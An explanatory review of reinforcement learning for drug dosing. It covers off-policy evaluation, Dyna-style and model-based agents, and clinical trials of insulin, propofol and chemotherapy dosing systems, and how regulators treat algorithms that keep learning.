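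*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared time windows of different lengths. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows had the best overall performance and stability. Measurements and doses are less likely to get out of order in shorter windows, but they still can.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris recommend keeping the original times and discounting each reward by the time that actually passed. Petch and colleagues' warfarin agent also allows for irregular gaps between visits.

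### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would have done using records of treatment under a different one. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. In the version that *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses, each patient's weight is proportional to

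$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose, divided by the probability that the doctors would give it. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards.

If the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and doctors give that dose half the time, each match doubles the statistical weight of a patient's record and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions, so only about one patient in 262,000 would match every time. Most hospital datasets would contain no such patient.

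The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information as the weighted records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites a study in which 2,531 intensive care admissions had an effective sample size of 3.33. In the paper's own test of a random policy on 500 patients, one patient had almost 99% of the total weight. A policy that stays close to the doctors' choices has a larger effective sample size but less room to improve on those choices.

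Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights. It trains a separate value function for the new policy, using the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Fitted Q-evaluation is less prone to overestimation than Q-learning because it uses the value of the dose that the policy would give next, not the dose with the highest estimate. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that estimates from the agents' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. But fitted Q-evaluation's values for unrecorded doses are still guesses, and it cannot remove confounding. It produced the apparent advantage over doctors that disappeared when Rhee corrected the reward.

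Because the patients were virtual, Frost, Vaidya and Harris could compare the estimated returns with those the agents actually achieved. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate when they kept the original timings. When they used two- or four-hour windows, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, because the data used to score the agents contained the same distortions as the training data.

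A favourable result on past records may also be weak evidence that the agent makes good decisions. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to work out when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients with septic shock. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports that starting earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital than usual care. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor quoted in the article, sees this as support for earlier vasopressin, which guidelines already favour, but not as evidence that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians.

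## Does combining the two approaches keep the strengths of both?

Past records contain few of the doses an agent needs to compare, because doctors avoid doses they expect to do harm. A patient model can simulate the effects of the missing doses, and an agent can then learn a policy from the results. In simulation, agents trained this way learn from fewer patients than agents without a model, and they adapt better than a fixed policy. Few studies have compared them with a planner that uses the same model, so it is much less clear that they dose better than the planner does.

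The patient model can have several roles in a combination:

- It generates practice data for a learned policy or value function.
- It estimates something about the patient that nobody measured, and the learned policy uses the estimate.
- It simulates the next few steps, and a learned value function estimates what follows.

It can also screen a learned policy's doses, as in Kwon and colleagues' safety check.

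### Practising between real doses

Sutton's Dyna method, from 1991, alternates between real and simulated experience. For a dosing agent, it works like this:

1. The agent gives a dose and records the state, dose, reward and next state.
2. It updates its Q-values from the record, as any Q-learning agent would.
3. It updates its patient model from the same record.
4. It picks a recorded state, uses the model to simulate a few more doses from there, and updates its Q-values from the simulated results.
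5. It repeats step 4 many times before the next real dose.

An insulin agent that runs ten three-step simulations after every five-minute reading gets 8,640 simulated steps a day as well as 288 real ones. The simulated steps contain no new information about the patient, but they let the agent use its model to update the Q-values much faster. In the earlier example, Q-learning needed 22 attempts to correct most of the error in one estimate. A Dyna agent could make most of those attempts in simulation.

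Designers prefer short simulated runs because errors accumulate in long ones and the agent then learns wrong associations, according to *Counter-Dyna* (2026), which applies the method to heating and cooling buildings. If a model's glucose forecast drifts upwards by 1 mg/dL every five minutes, it will be 3 mg/dL too high after 15 minutes but 48 mg/dL too high after four hours. Starting each short run from a recorded state removes the accumulated error.

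A three-step simulated run ends 15 minutes after the dose, before insulin has had most of its effect. The agent accounts for later effects by adding its estimated value for the last simulated state. Over many overlapping runs, the penalty for low blood glucose two hours later can still lower the estimated value of the dose that caused it, provided the state includes the insulin still active.

Short simulated runs don't help if the model predicts that insulin raises glucose, because even the first step is then wrong. They also stay close to the states in the agent's data, so a warfarin agent with no records of high INRs would get little training in handling them.

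Real experience can correct the model's errors only if it has enough weight relative to simulated experience. Suppose a dose has a true value of −8, but the model's simulations give −4. With 30 simulated updates for every real one, the estimate settles at about −4.1. More simulation speeds up learning but also makes the agent more dependent on the model.

Outside medicine, the agent in *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* reached the required reward after 180 episodes with 800 simulated runs, but took longer with 400 and longest with none. In dosing, Basu and colleagues' 2026 insulin agent also used Dyna-style learning, and a borrowed glucose model helped it only with patients similar to those the model came from.

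### Practising with known equations

A designer who already has a PK/PD model can train an agent on it instead of learning a new model. Ribba, Bräm and colleagues did this for propofol in *Population model-enhanced reinforcement learning to enable precision dosing*. Their agent dosed virtual patients to bring the bispectral index (BIS), a measure of consciousness, from 93.6 (fully conscious) to a target of 55. Every second, the agent either gave a dose or withheld it. The standard protocol gave a dose whenever the BIS was above 55.

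A Q-learning agent trained only on simulated trial records, in which every patient had received the standard protocol, needed more than 500 patients to get within a factor of two of that protocol's accuracy. When the agent could also try new dosing sequences on the PK/PD model, it needed only 100 patients to be 60% more accurate than the protocol. It learned to start reducing the dose about ten seconds earlier, which smoothed the swings around the target. The records had few examples of this because the protocol never cut back early.

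The journal paper that followed, *Model enhanced reinforcement learning to enable precision dosing* (2022), gives different figures. Learning from records required records from more than 100 patients to match the accuracy of standard dosing, and embedding the model cut errors by 90%.

Both results come from very favourable conditions because, according to *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, the training data came from the true PK/PD model, so the agent had no model errors to learn. The comparisons also leave out planners such as a model predictive controller, which could use the true equations to predict the overshoot and stop early too. The study therefore shows that a good model is very useful for training, but not that a learned policy is a better way to use the model than planning.

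Ribba and colleagues also report that a measurement error of just 1% greatly affected "the predictive method", while 40% variation in the model's parameters did not affect accuracy. By "the predictive method" they probably mean Q-learning with the embedded model, since they tested no Bayesian or predictive controller. They call the variation "intra-individual", but in their simulated trials they varied the parameters across a population. The journal paper also describes differences between people, and reports that the agent coped with up to 50% variation in pharmacokinetic parameters and 25% in pharmacodynamic ones. The result is therefore poor evidence that the agent could adapt to a patient whose response changes during an operation.

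Small measurement errors may matter so much because the decisions are made so quickly. If the BIS takes two minutes to fall from 93.6 to 55, it falls by about 0.3 points a second. At the target of 55, a 1% error is 0.55 points, enough to hide the change from one second to the next. A difference in clearance affects many readings in a row, so the agent has more time to respond to it.

The agent's accuracy improved by a further 20% when its state included the drug concentrations in the model's compartments. These values were exact in the simulation, but for a real patient, software would have to estimate them with the PK/PD model, and any error would affect the dose.

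### One agent for everyone or one for each patient

*Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) studied givinostat, a drug under development for polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. The researchers' Q-learning agents normally adjusted the dose every 28 days to bring platelets, white cells and the proportion of red cells into range. The researchers trained one agent on 98 virtual patients together, then a separate agent for each patient, and compared both approaches with the protocol for a planned clinical trial.

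| Result over eight months | Trial protocol | One shared agent | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three blood measures in range at the end | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Median time to a stable response | 105 days | 99 days | 47 days |
| Patients with severe toxicity at some point | 12% | 44% | 0% |

The shared agent controlled the disease no better than the handwritten protocol and caused much more toxicity. It started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day, while the protocol started them on 100 mg. In ten new groups of virtual patients, 40% had severe toxicity under the agent, compared with 14% under the protocol.

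The individual agents did extremely well, but each had trained on an exact copy of its patient, with no measurement error. Much of their advantage came from choosing the right starting dose. A clinic would have to choose that dose before it had any measurements of the patient's response.

The reward also differed between the agents. De Carlo and colleagues originally gave no reward when severe toxicity occurred, which led the shared agent to choose doses too low to work well. They softened this penalty for the shared agent but kept it unchanged for the individual agents. Some of the difference in toxicity may therefore come from the reward.

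Two of the same researchers then tested a more realistic version with the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, which lowers platelets and neutrophils. In *Model-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Precision Dosing of Carboplatin* (2026), Gaiffi, Tosca and Magni trained a shared Q-learning agent on 120 virtual patients and used it to choose the first dose. After each three-week round, their software estimated the patient's PK/PD parameters from the new measurements, then trained a new agent on those parameters to choose the next dose.

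This method was tested on 41 virtual patients over five rounds. The shared agent caused 286 episodes of grade 4 toxicity. Individual agents trained on each patient's exact parameters caused 98, although their average dose was only 3% lower (560 mg compared with 576 mg). The agents with estimated parameters performed between these two, which suggests that updating the model improves on a fixed policy.

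Even the best of these results is poor. The 98 episodes average 2.4 per patient over five rounds, and the shared agent's 286 episodes average 7.0. These rates are hard to reconcile with Gaiffi and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm generally avoided severe toxicity.

It is also unclear why the software needs to train a new agent after each round. With five doses to choose from, there are only 3,125 ways to dose five rounds, so a computer could simulate them all with the patient's estimated parameters and pick the best. Q-learning should be more useful when there are too many plans to simulate.

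### Using learned values in a search

An insulin planner can't simulate every plan for the rest of a person's life. It can simulate $H$ steps and use a value function for everything after that:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

The agent scores each plan by adding the discounted reward the patient model predicts to the learned value of the state at the end of the plan. Suppose a large evening bolus has a predicted discounted reward of −10 over four hours and a small one has −14. A planner that counted only those four hours would give the large bolus. But if the large bolus leaves a lot of insulin active, the discounted value of the final state might be −30, compared with −5 after the small one. The totals are then −40 and −19, so the agent gives the small bolus.

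Relying on the patient model for the first four hours and on the value function after that could prevent the early-morning lows that the insulin planner with a four-hour horizon caused. If the agent had learned the value function from the same model, however, both could contain the same mistake.

Maier and colleagues use learned values in a different way in their paclitaxel study. Treatment lasts only six rounds, so their program can simulate all of them and doesn't need a value for the end of the plan. Instead, the learned values help it decide which doses to try first. In their combined method, the patient model generates practice data, estimates the patient's lowest neutrophil count and simulates the rest of the treatment:

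1. Before treatment, the program simulates many patients from the general population and learns a value for each dose in each situation.
2. It uses these values to choose the first dose from the patient's sex, age and initial neutrophil count.
3. After each round, it uses the patient's measured counts to update the distribution of PK/PD parameters.
4. It estimates how low the neutrophils fell during the round.
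5. It simulates the remaining rounds with the updated parameters, revises the values and chooses the next dose.

The fourth step matters because a blood test can miss the lowest count. Suppose neutrophils fall to 0.4 billion per litre on day 11 and recover to 1.1 billion by the test on day 15. The patient reached grade 4, but a policy based on the test would use grade 2 and choose the next dose as if the last one had been fairly safe. The model can estimate the lowest count from the whole curve, which also reduces the effect of measurement error. But if the model is wrong about when or how far neutrophils fall, the policy receives the wrong grade.

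To learn the values before treatment, the program repeatedly simulates the dose $d$ with the highest score in state $s$:

$$q(s,d) + \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,d)+1}$$

Here $q$ is the average return so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,d)$ is the number of times the program has tried the dose there, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 visits, one dose has an average return of 0.9 from 80 tries and another has 0.7 from 4 tries. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, their scores are 0.92 and 1.1, so the program tries the second dose again.

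During treatment there is less time to search, so the program multiplies the exploration term by a share that is larger for doses with high values in the original tree. If the second dose's share is 5%, its score is 0.72, and the program searches more promising doses instead. Go-playing programs use a similar search. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Dyna-T, which adds this type of search to Dyna, but cautions that building and maintaining the tree could take too much computation in simple tasks.

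### Did the combination beat its parts?

Maier and colleagues compared six ways to dose paclitaxel in 1,000 virtual patients, aiming to avoid both grade 0 (too weak a dose) and grade 4.

| Method | Updates the PK/PD model for the patient | Plans beyond the next round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, cut by 20% after grade 4 | No | No | Lowest neutrophil counts |
| Published dosing table using drug exposure | No | No | Higher counts, but more grade 0 |
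| Learned decision tree | No | Yes | Far less grade 0 and 4 than with the two methods above |
| Best-estimate (MAP) dosing | Yes | No | Grade 4 increased from round to round |
| Dosing with the full distribution | Yes | No | Grades 0 and 4 much rarer in later rounds |
| Combined method | Yes | Yes | Similar to dosing with the full distribution |

The combined method's results varied less than those of methods that did not track the patient's individual uncertainty, but it performed about as well as a method that used the full distribution without reinforcement learning. Maier, Hartung and colleagues say in their conference abstract, *Linking Bayesian data assimilation and reinforcement learning for model-informed precision dosing*, that the combination "provides the best of both worlds". It does combine long-term planning with individual updating, but the planning did not clearly improve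 the outcome.

One reason may be that later rounds carried little weight in the agent's objective. The analysis used a discount factor of 0.5, so even at the first dose, when all six rounds remain, the next round carries about half of the total weight. Planning ahead might be more useful with a higher discount factor or a drug with more cumulative harm.

The methods also had slightly different goals. Dosing with the full distribution penalised grade 4 twice as much as grade 0. The learned methods received a reward of 1 for grades 1 to 3, −1 for grade 0 and −2 for grade 4. The expected reward is therefore

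$$1 - 2P(\text{grade 0}) - 3P(\text{grade 4})$$

so a grade 4 outcome was only 1.5 times as costly as grade 0. Maier and colleagues suggest that this difference in weighting may explain the small differences in results.

The simulation was also simpler than real chemotherapy. It did not include other drugs, missed treatment or dose cuts for side effects unrelated to blood cells. Its rate of grade 4 toxicity also differed from that in the clinical trial it imitated. The virtual patients followed a known PK/PD model, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the combined method would work if the model were wrong.

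### Correcting the model with real outcomes

In her dissertation, Maier argues that some model error is inevitable because small clinical trials don't represent the full range of patients. Maier and colleagues propose correcting the learned values with real outcomes. When a patient finishes treatment, the program would calculate the return they achieved and update the values for the doses they received. This would work even if the doctor didn't follow the program's advice, and hospitals could do it without sharing patient data.

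Such a correction would probably be slow. Each patient provides only one path through the tree, and five rounds with five possible grades give 3,125 histories, before counting differences in sex, age, initial neutrophils and dose. Confounding from the doctors' choices could also bias the updates.

Maier's dissertation proposes a second solution, which is to update the population's PK/PD parameters as each new patient is treated. Hospitals would need to share only summaries of individual results. Updating the parameters should use data more efficiently, because one revised parameter changes predictions for every dose and every later patient. However, new parameter values can't fully correct equations with the wrong form, such as the proportional tacrolimus equations that failed when the dose changed.

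## What has been tested in people?

Among dosing agents, the controllers in automated insulin systems have the strongest evidence from people. Most of these controllers predict glucose with a patient model or follow a fixed formula, and did not learn to dose by reinforcement learning. Trials of reinforcement learning agents have been much smaller. One tested a model-based agent for insulin in 16 hospital patients, and another tested a model-free agent for propofol in 15 healthy volunteers. Neither trial had a control group, and the researchers trained both agents before treatment began.

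### The controllers in today's insulin systems

An automated insulin system connects a glucose sensor to a pump through a control algorithm. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes PID control as one of the most established methods and model predictive control as more ambitious, because it acts before glucose leaves the target range. Other controllers use fuzzy logic, which turns expert rules such as "give more insulin if glucose is high and rising" into graded doses. Although a PID controller makes no forecast, it isn't a model-free learner, since it doesn't learn from outcomes.

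Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a randomised crossover trial comparing personalised model predictive control with PID control. Each participant received both treatments in random order, which reduced the effect of differences between people on the comparison. Glucose was in range 74.4% of the time with predictive control and 63.7% with PID. Five hours after an unannounced meal with 65 grams of carbohydrate, glucose was 181 mg/dL with predictive control and 220 mg/dL with PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly.

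The ranking of commercial systems is less clear. In an analysis of 28 randomised trials in type 1 diabetes, the MiniMed 780G, whose controller builds on the PID formula, had the highest time in range. But commercial systems also differ in how aggressively they automate insulin delivery, so this result does not show that PID is the better method.

Most randomised trials compare a whole system with ordinary treatment. Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026) review several of these trials in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*.

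| Adults with type 2 diabetes | System | Comparison | In range, system | In range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 319 | Control-IQ+ | Usual injections or pump, with a glucose sensor | 64% | 52% |
| 28 | CamAPS HX | Usual insulin treatment | 66% | 32% |
| 26, on dialysis | CamAPS HX | Usual insulin treatment | 53% | 38% |
| 17 | DBLG1 | Pump and sensor without automation | 76% | 61% |

The largest trial lasted 13 weeks and recorded one episode of severe low blood sugar, in a person using the automated system. In the two CamAPS HX trials, people on usual treatment wore glucose sensors but could not see the readings, so some of the benefit may have come from the sensor and pump. The 17-person trial better isolates the controller's effect because participants had a pump and sensor in both periods. These trials show that automated control works in people, but none compares a model-based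 agent with a model-free one.

Some controllers, such as CamAPS FX, keep updating their estimates of a person's insulin needs during treatment, but the update procedure stays the same.

Most commercial systems still need users to announce their meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that work without announcements, many tested only in simulation. Typical algorithms took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. Injected insulin then takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and peaks after one to two hours, so a better dosing policy can remove only part of the delay.

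### A neural network that copied a controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia compared a neural network that controls insulin delivery with an established predictive controller. According to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours at a hotel. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the predictive controller, a difference of about 17 minutes. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which makes it easier to run on a pump.

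The researchers trained the network to reproduce the predictive controller's doses. It did not learn from the doses' effects on glucose, so this result is not evidence for model-free learning. The similar results show that the network copied the controller accurately enough for a short hotel stay.

A smaller version of the network takes up 11 kilobytes, about 1/300 the size of its predecessor. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. Six adults used it for a week, and their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time when they did not announce meals. The trial was too small to show whether this was better than their usual systems.

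### A model-based agent for hospital patients

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an agent called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven periods, such as before and after breakfast.

They first trained a patient model to predict glucose up to a day ahead. In patients from another hospital, its predictions were wrong by 41 mg/dL on average. They then trained a policy jointly on the outcomes of recorded doses, the outcomes of doses simulated with the patient model, and the doctors' doses. Training on the doctors' doses keeps the policy close to normal practice, much like the offline methods that penalise unrecorded doses.

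To recommend doses, the agent simulates several seven-step plans and keeps the ten best at each step. It scores each plan by adding the patient model's predicted rewards for the next day to the learned value of the final state, so it is model-based in use. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of that final value to 48%. One weakness is that the reward is −1 for any glucose below 70 mg/dL, so readings of 35 and 65 are penalised equally.

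Before the trial, an expert panel chose doses for 40 patients. The agent's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior doctors. This shows that the agent dosed like an experienced doctor, but not that patients would do better.

The trial followed 16 patients with type 2 diabetes for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the recommendations twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Wang and colleagues do not describe retraining the agent during the trial, although it used each patient's new readings as inputs.

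| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average finger-prick glucose | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had a severely low glucose, or a high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids called ketones). The patients would probably have improved without the agent, because they were in hospital to improve their glucose control, ate standard meals and had doctors checking every dose. Glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL) in the trial. Wang and colleagues had assumed a fall of this size, based on what clinicians achieve by adjusting insulin, when they calculated how many patients they needed.

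### The later randomised trial tested a different system

A randomised trial from the same Shanghai hospital and two others, published in 2025, tested a different system, iNCDSS. It was not a follow-up to the RL-DITR trial, which began recruiting later. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built iNCDSS with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The system learned to predict insulin doses from hospital records and did not use reinforcement learning.

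In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to have their insulin titrated for five days by the AI system iNCDSS or by senior doctors. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The system therefore met the trial's criterion of being no more than 6 points worse, but was not shown to be better. No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

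Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the system under supervision. Its results also show that a trial without a control group can be misleading. An earlier trial of iNCDSS in 23 patients had no control group, and average glucose fell from 204 to 142 mg/dL, a larger fall than with RL-DITR. When Ying and colleagues added a control group, senior doctors did about as well as the system.

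### A model-free agent for propofol

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on 15 healthy volunteers. They had trained it on a PK/PD model of one young man, varying how quickly the drug reached its site of action. A desktop computer completed the training in roughly a week, running 50 million simulations of 83 minutes each, or about 7,900 years of simulated anaesthesia.

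The model-free agent chose one of 15 infusion rates every five seconds. It received only the distance between the volunteer's BIS and the target, and how that distance was changing. Its reward was the negative of the distance. The researchers froze the policy before the study, so the agent did not learn from the volunteers.

Each volunteer spent about 30 minutes at a BIS target of 40 (deep sedation) and 30 minutes at 60 (lighter sedation), in random order. Halfway through each period, staff applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate the disturbance of surgery. The researchers wanted the BIS to be within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time.

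The paper's summary gives a median of 85.5%, which would meet that goal. But its figures for individual volunteers give a median of 76.1%, and only four of the 15 reached 80%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. In the individual figures, control was good at the lighter target, with a median of 89.1%, and worse at the deeper one, with a median of 67.2%.

Moore and colleagues suggest that deep sedation was harder partly because propofol stored in the tissues keeps entering the blood after the infusion stops. The agent's state contained no record of earlier doses, so it could not account for this directly. In pilot studies, the BIS had oscillated around the target until the researchers changed how the agent processed its inputs.

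The study also exposed a failure that the training simulator did not model. When the target rose from 40 to 60, the agent correctly stopped the infusion, but five of eight volunteers appeared to fall asleep naturally and their BIS stayed low. For one of them, a PK/PD model running alongside the agent predicted that the volunteer should be almost awake after ten minutes without propofol. Staff shook the volunteer's shoulder, and the BIS rose at once. The agent had no such forecast and would have kept waiting for the BIS to rise.

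Moore and colleagues call the control "patient-specific" because the agent worked in volunteers who were unusually sensitive or resistant to propofol. It adjusted each person's dose using feedback, but the dosing rule was the same for everyone. The study had no control group and compared the results with published figures for other controllers, so it cannot show that the agent was better than a PID or model-based controller. The volunteers were also healthy and aged 18 to 26, which makes them much easier to treat than surgical patients.

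Testing of later reinforcement learning agents for anaesthesia has not clearly gone further than this study. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three reinforcement learning studies from 2023 to 2025 in its main table, and all three were simulations.

### Has a model-free agent learned while treating patients?

None of these trials let a model-free agent adjust drug doses while it was still learning from the patients. The wider reviews don't contain a clear example either. Rodrigues and colleagues searched up to July 2026 for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing and included seven. They group the systems into decision support, adaptive bolus calculators, conversational programs, neural-network controllers and systems that respond to exercise, with no category for reinforcement learning.

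The review left out trials without a comparison group and drugs other than insulin, so a small study of this kind could still exist. The closest example in this field is HeartSteps, a phone app that learned from its users when to suggest a walk. The warfarin and sepsis agents trained on past records are not examples, because they learned from treatment that doctors had already given.

Moore and colleagues considered letting their agent learn during treatment but decided against it. They expected a fixed policy to be easier to get approved by an ethics board and, later, a regulator, because a safety case is more convincing when the policy cannot change after testing.

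### Rules for algorithms that change

Regulators approve a medical device based on tests of a particular version. In the United States, the manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If an insulin-dosing agent updated its policy every night, the version treating a patient next month would differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

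A US law passed in December 2022 offers a partial solution, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may still need one. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the first one.

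These rules suit some kinds of learning better than others. A manufacturer could plan for a controller to update one estimate of insulin sensitivity within fixed limits, and test the controller at both limits. It could also plan to retrain a policy every six months and release the new version only if it passes a fixed set of safety tests. Unrestricted learning by a deep network is much harder to include in a plan because nobody can list the policies it might learn.

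A patient model can make such a plan easier to write if its parameters have physiological meanings and known limits. Designers can restrict a model-free agent in a similar way, as Zhu and colleagues did with their bolus advisor.

### Telling personalisation from chance

An agent that learns during treatment may end up giving some people more insulin in the morning than in the evening. This may reflect a real difference in their needs, but noise in the glucose readings can also lead the agent to treat people differently. A chance result can reinforce itself, because the agent then gives the apparently better dose more often and collects less data on the alternative.

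The HeartSteps researchers developed a resampling test for this problem, under the title "Did we personalize?". For an insulin agent, it could work like this:

1. The researchers choose a measure of personalisation, such as the number of people for whom the agent clearly favoured larger morning doses.
2. They fit a model of each person's responses, then remove the difference between morning and evening while keeping the noise.
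3. They run the whole learning algorithm again on these simulated people, many times.
4. They compare the result of the real trial with the range of results from the reruns.

In a hypothetical trial of 40 people, the agent favoured larger morning doses for 12. If the reruns usually produce between 9 and 15 such people, chance alone would create the pattern seen in the trial. Chance is a poor explanation if none of 1,000 reruns produces more than 6.

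The researchers can also apply the test to one person by checking how often the reruns produce a pattern as strong as that person's. But if they test all 40 people separately with a 5% threshold, about two will pass by chance even if nobody's needs differ between morning and evening.

The test needs a realistic model of how people respond, even when the agent is model-free. Such a model is harder to build for insulin than for walking suggestions because each dose affects glucose for hours. If the simulated people lack those lasting effects, the reruns may underestimate how often chance produces a pattern.

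Passing the test would show that the agent responded to real differences, but not that patients benefited. To measure any benefit, researchers could randomly assign people to an agent that keeps learning or to the same agent with its policy frozen, and compare time in range and severe lows between the two groups.
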